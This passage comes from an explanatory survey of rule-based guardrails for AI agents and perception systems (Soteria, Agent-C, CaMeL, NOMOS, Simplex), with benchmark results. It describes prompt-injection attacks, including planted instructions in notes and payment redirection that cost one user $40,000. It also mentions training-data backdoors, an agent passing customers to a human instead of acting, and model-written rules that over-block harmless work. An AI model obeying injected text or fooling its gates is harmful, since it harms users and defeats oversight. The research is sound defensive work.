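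| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The plan clearly helped Claude Opus 4.6 finish the retail tasks. Without any guardrail, the model completed 53.5% of them, even when violations didn't count against it. It often gathered all the necessary information and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change.

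On Toolathlon, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail and only 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria still produced more completions that broke no rules, because most of the unguarded completions broke at least one. Many of these rules concern procedure, such as listing a folder's contents before writing a file, so the size of the improvement depends on how much such steps matter.

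The main results come from one attempt per task. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria still had no rule violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and Soteria reduced its cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

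### What the plan and the monitor contribute

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks.

| System | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
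| The same with the monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Even with verified plans and sub-plans, the agents broke rules on 20% of tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 42% with Gemini 3 Flash. Since nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, most of its violations probably happened because the model departed from the plan. The monitor brought conformance to 100%.

The monitor also accounted for the largest rise in success, 24 points with Gemini 3 Flash. The share of tasks completed, with or without violations, was 62% both before and after the researchers added the monitor, so the whole gain came from fewer completed tasks including a violation.

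The experiment does not test the monitor without a plan, so it does not show how much planning adds to a good rule layer. AgentSpec is the nearest comparison, but the researchers had to translate their rules into its format, and the translated rules missed some violations that Soteria's monitor would have blocked.

Conformance here means obeying 98 formal rules. A language model drafted them, and the researchers spent a few hours per benchmark checking them and adding missing ones. The researchers made further corrections and additions while auditing the results. As with LeanGuard, the gate enforces the same rules that define a violation, so a score of 100% does not mean every action followed the written policy. For example, the formal cancellation rule allows any customer with insurance to cancel, but the airline's policy also requires the insurance to cover the reason for cancelling.

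### Duties that follow an action

Two of the 98 rules require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. A gate cannot enforce a requirement about a later action, but a plan already contains the later steps, so Dafny can check that a read of the same file follows each write on every path.

This proof covers only the plan. If the model stops before reading the file, the monitor finds the unfulfilled duty when it checks the completed task, but by then there is no call left to block. In strict mode, Soteria prompts the model to continue if it stops too early, which makes it more likely to read the file but doesn't guarantee it.

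Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C handles such duties without a plan. It adds the proposed call to the list of earlier calls and uses Z3, a logic solver, to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open one because it can still close the file later. If the agent tries to finish while the file is open, the run ends in an error state. The proof that Agent-C's runs obey the rules covers only runs that end normally. Z3 also establishes only that a suitable series of calls exists, and the tool for closing files might still fail.

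### Agent-C: solving at every call

When a rule requires one action to come before another, Agent-C can steer the agent as well as stop it. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a camera, and an agent with a different guardrail looked up the order before confirming the customer's identity. Agent-C rejects that look-up and has the model generate another call, so the agent identifies the customer first.

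Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-Bench, an earlier version of the airline and retail benchmark. Here too, success required full compliance.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
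| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% throughout, again measured against the rules it enforced, so perfect conformance doesn't require a verified plan. The gains in task success were much smaller than most of Soteria's. This fits the idea that planning helps agents finish tasks, but the two studies used different models and rules.

One experiment comes close to directly comparing integrated rules with an outside check. It used the small open model Qwen3-8B to test two Agent-C methods. The more integrated method backs up within a call, while the other restarts the whole call. Both obeyed every rule, so closer integration did not make the agent safer in this test. Backing up did raise the success rate, to 42.1% from 36.5% on retail tasks and to 39.3% from 36.7% on airline tasks. It also reduced the number of tokens the model generated, by 40% on retail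 tasks and 54% on airline tasks.

### CaMeL: keeping data from becoming instructions

A plan can also protect an agent from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or email. The developer Simon Willison traces the problem to language models receiving the user's instructions and untrusted text in a single stream of tokens. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, separates the instructions from the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

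Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. One model, which sees the request but never the notes, writes a short program:

1. Fetch the notes.
2. Have a second model summarise them.
3. Send the summary to the colleague.

The second model reads the notes but has no tools. If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, that instruction cannot add a fourth step, even if it goes undetected, because the program was complete before either model could have read it.

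The attacker can still influence the data, for example by making the summary false. If the program took the colleague's address from the notes, the attacker could also change the recipient. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that tracks where each value came from and checks a data-flow policy before every tool call. The policy might forbid sending anything derived from private files to anyone not allowed to read them.

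Strict policies can block a lot of legitimate work. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on. Randori, the paper's own system, completed about twice as many. It lets developers approve particular uses of untrusted data, which weakens security somewhat. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents another alternative, TACIT, which enforces data-flow rules through a programming language's type system. TACIT needs no separate planning model and completed about the same share of tasks as CaMeL. It stopped every attack except one, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review that recommended another. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the reply.

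CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when several protected agents pass work to one another.

Even with one agent, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, CaMeL can carry it out, since no outside text has interfered. The airline would still need a gate, a decision table or a verified plan to check whether the customer is entitled to cancel.

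## What if the model misreads the facts the rules depend on?

A gate, a decision table and a verified plan can all enforce the airline's cancellation policy, but only if they have the right facts. If the language model wrongly decides that a customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling, all three will approve a cancellation that the policy forbids. A car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" has the same weakness. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the condition evaluates to false and the car drives on. This happens whether the rule sits in a separate layer or helps compute the decision, as long as it relies on the network's output.

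A self-driving car may miss a pedestrian in heavy rain. This is an ordinary perception error, and because it leads the car to take the wrong action, developers can find it by comparing the car's actions with the correct ones. Training on more images of pedestrians in the rain will usually make such errors rarer. Attackers can also cause misreadings by tampering with the training data. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) found that logical rules do not stop the network from learning these misreadings, but can limit the harm when the attacker's aim contradicts the rules.

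A reasoning shortcut is harder to notice because the model reaches the right decisions from the wrong facts. It can arise when developers train a network only on correct decisions and leave it to work out the concepts. DeepProbLog learns this way when its labels give the sum of two digits but not the digits themselves.

### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. Its network reports "pedestrian" and "red light", but the training images are labelled only "stop" or "go". Suppose the network learns the two concepts the wrong way round, and developers then reuse it in an ambulance with a new rule that lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian.

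| Real scene | Network's report | Ordinary rule | Ambulance in an emergency | Correct action for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, no red light | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The car takes the right action in every scene, so no test of its driving would reveal the swap. The ambulance waits at a red light on an empty road and drives into a pedestrian, even though each of its decisions follows correctly from its rule and the reported facts.

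The swap also makes the car's log wrong, even before anyone changes the rule. If the car stops for a pedestrian, the log gives a red light as the reason. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that shortcuts undermine formal verification too. Engineers might prove that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian, but this would not prove that it stops for real pedestrians.

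### Why more data may not help

Training adjusts a network until its actions match the labels. The swapped network's actions already match, so training it on another million images of the same four kinds of scene would not correct the swap.

Marconato and colleagues make this precise by counting the ways of reading the concepts that training cannot rule out. Let g be the true facts in a scene, α(g) the facts that the network reports, and β the action that follows from the rule. A mapping α fits the training data perfectly if

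β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the data

For the car, α must report a clear road correctly, because only that report leads to "go". It can report each of the other three scenes as any of the three combinations that lead to "stop", which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. The data already contain every possible combination, so more examples cannot reduce the number.

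The researchers confirmed this in experiments with complete data. In one task, the rule tested whether an odd number of three facts were true. They trained 30 nearly perfect networks with each of three methods, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. In another task, the networks added two handwritten digits, with all 100 pairs in the training data. Between 83% and 100% of the networks had learned shortcuts, depending on the method. For example, a network that processes both digits together can output them in the wrong order and still get the sum right, since 3 + 1 equals 1 + 3.

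Reading each digit separately with the same network eliminated the shortcuts in both tasks. The same restriction would work for the car. If the "red light" report could depend only on whether there was a red light, and the "pedestrian" report only on whether there was a pedestrian, only the correct mapping would remain. But this is much harder to arrange on the road, because a street scene doesn't come with a separate image for each concept.

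New data helps if it contains combinations missing from the original data. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes a set of digit pairs that contains only 0 with 6 and 2 with 8. A network could read these as 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 and still get both sums right. Adding the pair 0 and 2 would expose the mistake, because the network would read it as 3 + 5 and get 8 instead of 2.

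### How symmetrical rules create shortcuts

The word "or" treats its two conditions alike, so exchanging them leaves the result unchanged. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. One of their examples has four images, which show 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The network must use each digit once and obey two rules:

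- The first and fourth digits add up to 3.
- The second and third digits add up to 3.

The only pairs that add up to 3 are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go in either place, and each can go in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid readings. Seven of them are shortcuts. If a person labels the second image as 1, the third must be 2, and two readings remain. Labeling the first image as well leaves only one.

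Other symmetries are less obvious. Suppose there are three images, and each digit must be one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. The readings 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all obey the rules. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, so a developer who checked only for swaps would miss the ambiguity. In this case, labeling one image is enough to identify the correct reading.

Developers can search for shortcuts before training. They give a logic solver the rules, exclude the intended reading, and have it look for another. Takemura and colleagues did this for eight benchmark tasks, and each search took about half a second or less. In two of the tasks, no shortcut remained once the network had to use each label exactly once. For BDD-OIA, a benchmark of real driving scenes, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 alternative readings. That count overstates the ambiguity, because the researchers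 described each non-digit task with only two to eight artificial examples, and a full training set would rule out some of the alternatives. Even so, removing every shortcut from their version of BDD-OIA required fixing the meaning of all 21 network outputs.

### Right actions, wrong concepts

To measure how common shortcuts are, researchers need data with labels for the concepts as well as the decisions. Most report an F1 score, which is 100 when there are no missed cases or false detections and falls as either increases. On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog scored 71 for actions but only 39 for concepts. For some actions, the network predicted the same set of concepts in every scene.

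Results can be more extreme when the training data leave out many combinations. In one digit task, the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. A network trained with the semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) tested the ambulance example in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They trained five systems on simulated traffic scenes, then evaluated them under rules that let the vehicle pass red lights in an emergency.

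| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP, a pretrained image model | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The first two rows are the best test of reusing concepts, because developers can give these systems the new rules directly. Both systems still performed worse after the change. The concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then combines them with a simple learned formula, scored only 61 for concepts despite having concept labels for about 700 examples. The last two systems have no explicit concepts, so the researchers had to extract them with a separate technique, which can add its own errors. The CLIP-based network had the lowest concept score but was least affected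 by the change, so a low concept score does not always lead to a large drop.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Task | Concept score before | Concept score after | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for all concepts | Real driving | 39 | 61 | 21 labels for every training image |
| Penalty for neglecting some concepts | Real driving | 39 | 48 | No extra labels |
| Learning sums and products together | Digits | 0 (sums only), 38 (products only) | 99.8 | A second task with the same concepts |
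| Prototypes | Digits | 4 | 96 | One labelled image per digit |
| Prototypes | Real driving | 8 | 16 | 126 images with 21 labels each |

All these figures are for DeepProbLog. The first three rows come from Marconato and colleagues and the last two from Andolfi and Giunchiglia. The two teams had very different starting scores on the driving images, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

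Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, and Bortolotti and colleagues call it the only one that works in general. But it is expensive, and it slightly reduced the driving system's score for actions, from 71 to 68. It also depends on accurate labels. Many of the driving images had wrong labels for the concepts that determine whether a left turn is allowed, and the network still identified those concepts poorly.

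Labelling only some of the concepts may not be enough. On the digit task with all-even and all-odd pairs, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1 when only some of the digits were labelled. It also stayed at 0.1 with a penalty that pushes the network to use every digit equally often, but combining the two raised it to 88. The same combination brought Logic Tensor Networks to 99 but a network with the semantic loss to only 42, so developers can't assume that a remedy for one system will work as well for another.

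Training on several tasks at once helps because the concepts must give the right answers in all of them. In the driving example, developers could train the network on ordinary and emergency scenes together. The emergency labels distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, which reduces the 27 mappings to 4. The three remaining shortcuts misreport red lights only when a pedestrian is present, and neither rule depends on the light in that case. A third rule might, however. The developers must also anticipate the emergency task before they train the network.

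Prototypes make better use of a few labels. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, then averages the lists for a concept's labelled examples to get that concept's prototype. It assigns a new image to the concept with the nearest prototype, so resemblance to the labelled examples counts during training, along with the rules. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead pretrained an ordinary network on the same labelled digits and altered copies of them, its concept score was 55. On a second task, with coloured shapes, pretraining reached 91 and prototypes reached 94, so most of the gain there came from the labels themselves.

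When one concept in the shape task had no labelled example, the score for prototypes fell from 94 to 65, and when two had none, it fell to 42. On the real driving images, the gain from 8 to 16 was smaller than the variation between training runs. Prototypes are a promising remedy for simple images, but there is little evidence yet that they work for real driving. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) develops the same idea, again with one labelled example per concept. Changing how the network connects to the rules can also help. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports fewer shortcuts on digit tasks when each network output corresponds to exactly one logical fact.

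Another approach is to use uncertainty estimates, which warn people about a shortcut without removing it. Developers can train several networks that all choose the right actions but may interpret the concepts differently. If one network detects a pedestrian where another detects a red light, the system can slow down or ask a person to label that image. A method called BEARS aims to provide such warnings, and according to Andolfi and Giunchiglia it also helps developers choose which examples to label. If all the networks confuse the concepts in the same way, they will agree on the wrong concepts and the system will give no warning.

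### Where a rule layer gets its facts

A rule layer outside the model can still inherit the model's errors. A layer that brakes whenever the camera network reports a pedestrian is completely separate by the removal test, but it will fail to brake whenever the network misses one. The airline's cancellation gate avoids this problem for the booking time, which it reads from the database, but not for the insurance question, which the model has to judge. The airline can have a person decide that question, or accept that the gate will sometimes act on the model's mistakes.

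A car can get independent facts from a second sensor. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which applies the Simplex idea of a simple, verified backup to obstacle detection. The main network drives the car, while a safety layer looks for obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The layer uses a conventional geometric algorithm, and engineers have worked out which obstacles it is certain to detect. An obstacle at distance x qualifies if its height y satisfies

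y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The layer will then detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 24 metres per second, ignoring any delay. Below that speed, the layer can stop the car in time even if the network misses the obstacle.

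The layer only has to detect that something is there, so misclassifying an object does not affect it. In the ambulance example, it would detect a pedestrian standing in the road and could brake even if the camera network had reported a red light. But it cannot detect whether a light is red, so it could not enforce the other half of the original rule. Its guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car.

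Perception Simplex brakes too often because it cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in. Synergistic Simplex therefore lets the safety layer use the main network's lane markings. The layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores those farther away.

Bansal and colleagues trace how faults can spread to decide which of the network's outputs a safety layer may use. The layer must not use anything that the network's obstacle detection depends on, such as preprocessed sensor data. A single fault in that data could make both the network and the safety layer miss the same obstacle, which Perception Simplex rules out. The layer may use lane markings if the network doesn't use them to detect obstacles, because an error in obstacle detection alone then still cannot cause a collision.

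Using the lane markings adds risk when both the lane markings and the obstacle detection are wrong. Suppose wrong lane markings cause a failure 50% of the time on their own and mislead the safety layer 50% of the time, while an undetected obstacle causes a failure 80% of the time. With both faults present, the chance of failure is 90% without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 70% with Synergistic Simplex, so neither design offers a guarantee.

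The researchers tested the designs in a driving simulator. To simulate the main network failing to detect a stationary obstacle, they replayed the commands it had given on an empty road. They ran each test ten times.

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
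| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When an obstacle was in its own lane, the car stopped safely but did not finish the route. In a different simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the planning software, and the car drove around the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

These tests assumed that the lane markings were correct, so they don't show how the design performs when the markings are wrong. The lane markings and the obstacle detections came from the same neural network. They count as independent under the paper's definition, because neither is computed from the other, but they can still share a cause of failure. If glare disrupted the network, the network might both miss an obstacle and misplace the lane markings. The safety layer would still detect the obstacle, but it would conclude that the obstacle was in another lane and fail to brake. Markings from a separate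 network with its own camera would reduce this risk, though glare could affect both cameras.

A software gate can lose its independence in a similar way. Suppose the airline's agent can write to the field that records why a flight did not operate. If it wrongly enters "cancelled by the airline" and then tries to cancel the booking, the gate will find that entry in the database and approve the call.

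## What if the rules themselves are wrong or incomplete?

A gate with accurate facts can still make the wrong decision if its rule is wrong. For example, Soteria's cancellation rule omits the policy's condition that the insurance must cover the reason for cancelling, so its monitor would allow some cancellations that the policy forbids.

Organisations write policies for people, who can use common sense or ask what a sentence means. To turn that sentence into an executable rule, a developer or a language model has to choose the condition the rule tests, the actions it covers and the exceptions it allows.

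### Where policies lose their meaning

The simplest error in a rule is an omission. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), a language model translated 714 sentences from software requirements into access-control rules. The researchers themselves judged the rules faithful to 95.7% of the sentences. Of the 31 sentences with errors, 18 gave someone a permission or a duty that the rules left out, recording only that one item belonged to another.

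A rule can also cover too much. If a sentence lets a user see a patient's medical identifier but the rule written from it covers the whole patient record, the user can read everything in the record. The rule is still well formed, so structural tests rarely catch the error. They caught only 11 of 120 permissions that researchers had deliberately broadened in this way.

Some sentences have more than one reasonable meaning. "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" may or may not forbid an earlier visit to B. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compared four language-model translators on this kind of rule. All four gave formulas with the same meaning for 86.7% of the entries in a simple benchmark, which averaged nine words. For Virginia's driving laws, which averaged 273 words, they agreed only 25% of the time.

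When software translates a written policy into rules, an exception that appears far from the main rule can become a contradiction. One airline's policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. Amazon's translation software, described below, turned these passages into two separate rules, so a passenger refused boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund.

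Other terms cannot be translated without a new decision about what they mean. If a policy allows late claims when the delay is "reasonable", no database field shows whether 40 days is reasonable. Developers can set a 30-day limit instead, but that changes the policy, so someone with authority over the policy should approve it. Otherwise, a person or a model must judge each claim, and the gate can check only that a judgement is on record.

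Rules written by language models can be too broad or too narrow. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's 2024 model o1 write rules in AgentSpec. Given a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely, it banned pouring altogether, so a robot could not water a houseplant. Other rules were too narrow. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only to the fast lane, and a rule to protect configuration files covered only files named in its examples.

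For household robots, the paper reports that these rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, and recall the share of dangerous actions that the rules blocked. By those definitions, the rules missed 29% of dangerous actions. But the paper also reports that they stopped 95.56% of risky cases, which would make recall 95.56%, so it is unclear how many they missed. In other tests, the rules caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas handwritten rules prevented them in all eight.

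### The four passes of NOMOS

*NOMOS* describes a compiler that treats a language model's rules as untrusted drafts. It has four passes:

1. **Parse** splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract** has a language model turn each clause into candidate rules. The model picks a blocking condition from a fixed list that people have prepared.
3. **Resolve** uses ordinary code to check every candidate against the list of available tools. It repairs some candidates and rejects others.
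4. **Materialize** writes the surviving rules to a file, with the policy sentence behind each one and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model, the small open model gemma-4-26B. In an earlier version, the model wrote conditions freely and sometimes reversed them, so a rule blocked what the policy permitted. The fixed list ended these reversals. Because the model's output varies, the compiler runs extraction five times and keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of runs.

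For example, the model turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool when the cabin is basic economy. Resolve confirms that the condition is on the list, the tool exists, and the tool takes the reservation number the condition needs.

The compiler produced 79 candidates from the airline policy and 53 from the retail policy. Resolve found these structural defects:

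| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total repaired or rejected | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation, by email address or by name and postcode. The extracted rule blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two look-up tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past this point. Resolve removed those two tools from the rule and left the rest unchanged.

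If a rule checks an argument that its tool doesn't have, it would always block the tool in the airline and retail systems, but never in the researchers' version for AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. One AgentDojo rule checked an argument called "recipient", but the email tool's argument was called "recipients", so the rule did nothing.

After merging duplicates and dropping candidates without a majority, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules. When the researchers turned off all the checks in a separate experiment, eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A more capable model also produced an airline rule that could not work. The rule required authentication, although the airline system has no authentication tool, and would have blocked all 14 tools.

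Resolve checks for most defects one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass even if each blocks the tools needed to satisfy the other.

### Working rules with the wrong meaning

The structural checks show that a rule can work, but not that it matches the policy. For example, a telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. During development, the compiler turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

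The researchers found this error by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In conversations where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The rule also applied to the tool for resuming a phone line, but it would have refused none of the 44 calls to that tool. Developers therefore needed to detach the rule only from the payment tool.

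Replay can miss a mistake that affects fewer calls. The basic-economy rule passed every check, but it also refuses cabin upgrades that keep the same flights, even though the airline's policy allows them. The researchers had made the same mistake in the handwritten rules they used to measure violations. They discovered it only when another model checked a sample of refusals against the full policy.

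Other projects check a rule's meaning by translating it back into English. Habib and colleagues turned each rule into an English sentence and asked a language model whether the source stated it. Combined with a few simple checks, this sent 10.5% of the source sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett also translate the English back into logic and test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A difference means at least one translation is wrong, but the original translation may still contain an error even if the versions agree, because the later translations can preserve it.

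### What the violation rates measure

The researchers tested the compiled rules on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, using gemma-4-26B as the agent. They counted the calls that changed data and broke at least one rule in a separate, handwritten set.

| Tasks | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353 calls) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611 calls) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

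These reductions are large, but they cover only the clauses the researchers had encoded, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. An agent could break any other part of the policy without affecting the figures.

The handwritten set originally had nine retail rules, and the violation rate with the gate appeared to be 3.3%. An audit then found violations that two of those rules had missed, involving refunds to the wrong payment card and exchanges of an item for itself. The researchers added two rules to count them, and the measured rate rose to 6.9% although the gate had not changed. The compiler had missed the two clauses that the added rules cover, which accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

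The measured violation rate also depends on how one reads an ambiguous rule. The airline agent must obtain a "yes" before changing the database. If a customer agrees to two changes at once, the researchers' checker counts the second as a violation because the first used up the confirmation. If one "yes" can cover both, the airline rate without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, while the rate with the gate stays at 2.6%. The gate still helps a lot, but almost half of the original violations count as violations only under the stricter reading.

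The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate, because the gate refused 226 attempts. Even so, its task success rate was 47.6% with the gate and 39.2% without it. The retail agent's rate was 50.2% with the gate and 52.4% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant for single attempts, but the gated airline agent was significantly more likely to succeed on two, three or four attempts at the same task.

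### The cost to legitimate tasks

The drawbacks were clearer on AgentDojo. Its tasks have no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas. The main rule blocked actions aimed at a person, account or web address that the user had not named, though payments could also go to anyone in the account's transaction history.

| Area | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
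|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% / 0.0% | 79.2% / 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% / 3.6% | 75.0% / 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% / 0.0% | 87.5% / 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% / 0.0% | 90.5% / 14.3% |

On Slack, ordinary work often requires the agent to act on something it has just read, such as a link posted by a colleague. This rule treats the colleague's link the same way as an attacker's. An earlier set of Slack rules let the agent complete 57.1% of ordinary tasks, partly because some of the rules read arguments that their tools lacked and so did not work. Correcting those rules reduced the share of attacks that took effect from 14.3% to zero, but it also reduced ordinary task completion from 57.1% to 14.3%.

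The researchers also reran Progent, which writes a policy for each user request, on the same banking tasks with the same agent. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, while NOMOS reduced it to zero. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 70.8% with NOMOS. With only 16 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

Twelve of the 16 successful attacks against Progent occurred in two tasks, each a request to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request could not restrict where the money went. NOMOS's fixed rule blocked payments to the attacker's account. In one of the two tasks, it also blocked the real payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

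The comparison favours NOMOS in one respect. Its developers had already revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks in this benchmark, while Progent's policies had not been adjusted in this way.

The zero also leaves out some harmful payments. In 8 of 288 banking attacks, the agent sent the money to someone in the user's transaction history instead of the attacker. With a different model as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. One user who had only asked a question lost $40,000 in four payments. The gate allowed these payments because its policy permits payments to known recipients, so preventing these losses would require a better policy.

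### Amazon's policy checker

Amazon offers a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can test and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. If all three translations agree, a logic solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the policy, and the service approves the answer only if it does.

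The paper defines soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

In a test with 1,689 decisions and policy rules that nobody had corrected by hand, the service wrongly approved 10 answers, a soundness of 99.4%. A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and this one approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%.

A company can use this definition to see how often requests lead to wrong approvals, but a customer with an approved answer needs to know what share of approvals are wrong. For Amazon's service, 5.6% of its 179 approvals were wrong. When three language models acted as judges and all had to agree, 7.6% of approvals were wrong, but they approved 32.4% of the correct answers. Amazon's service therefore made fewer wrong approvals mainly because it approved fewer answers, although its approvals were also slightly more reliable.

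An unapproved answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot with an explanation. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself checked the revised answers, so this figure does not show how many were correct.

In a small test of 62 questions on the airline refund policy, human correction of the rules raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The work took several hours. One question for the experts was whether a passenger whose flight leaves five hours late can get a refund after taking it anyway. A better translation of the document could not have answered this, because the document does not cover it clearly.

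### Correcting a rule after deployment

When a gate refuses a call, developers can find the rule responsible, compare it with the policy and replace it without retraining the model. They can also keep the rules when they change models. NOMOS applied the same ten airline rules to Llama-3.3-70B, and violations fell from 86.9% of data-changing calls to 7.1%, although the agent made only 28 such calls with the gate.

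A mistake in a rule used for training is harder to remove. Suppose developers train the medicine network from the earlier example to avoid combining drugs A and B, then learn that the combination is safe. If training has lowered the network's probability for B, B has also become less likely for patients who need it alone, and deleting the rule will not reverse this. The developers must retrain the network or go back to an earlier version.

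An automatic check can have a similar effect if it rewards the wrong thing. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator partly by rewarding formulas that were neither contradictory nor always true. Of its translations, 86% were satisfiable, meaning some sequence of events could obey them, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference formula. The rewards improved accuracy, but a model can also earn them with a well-formed rule that doesn't mean what was intended.

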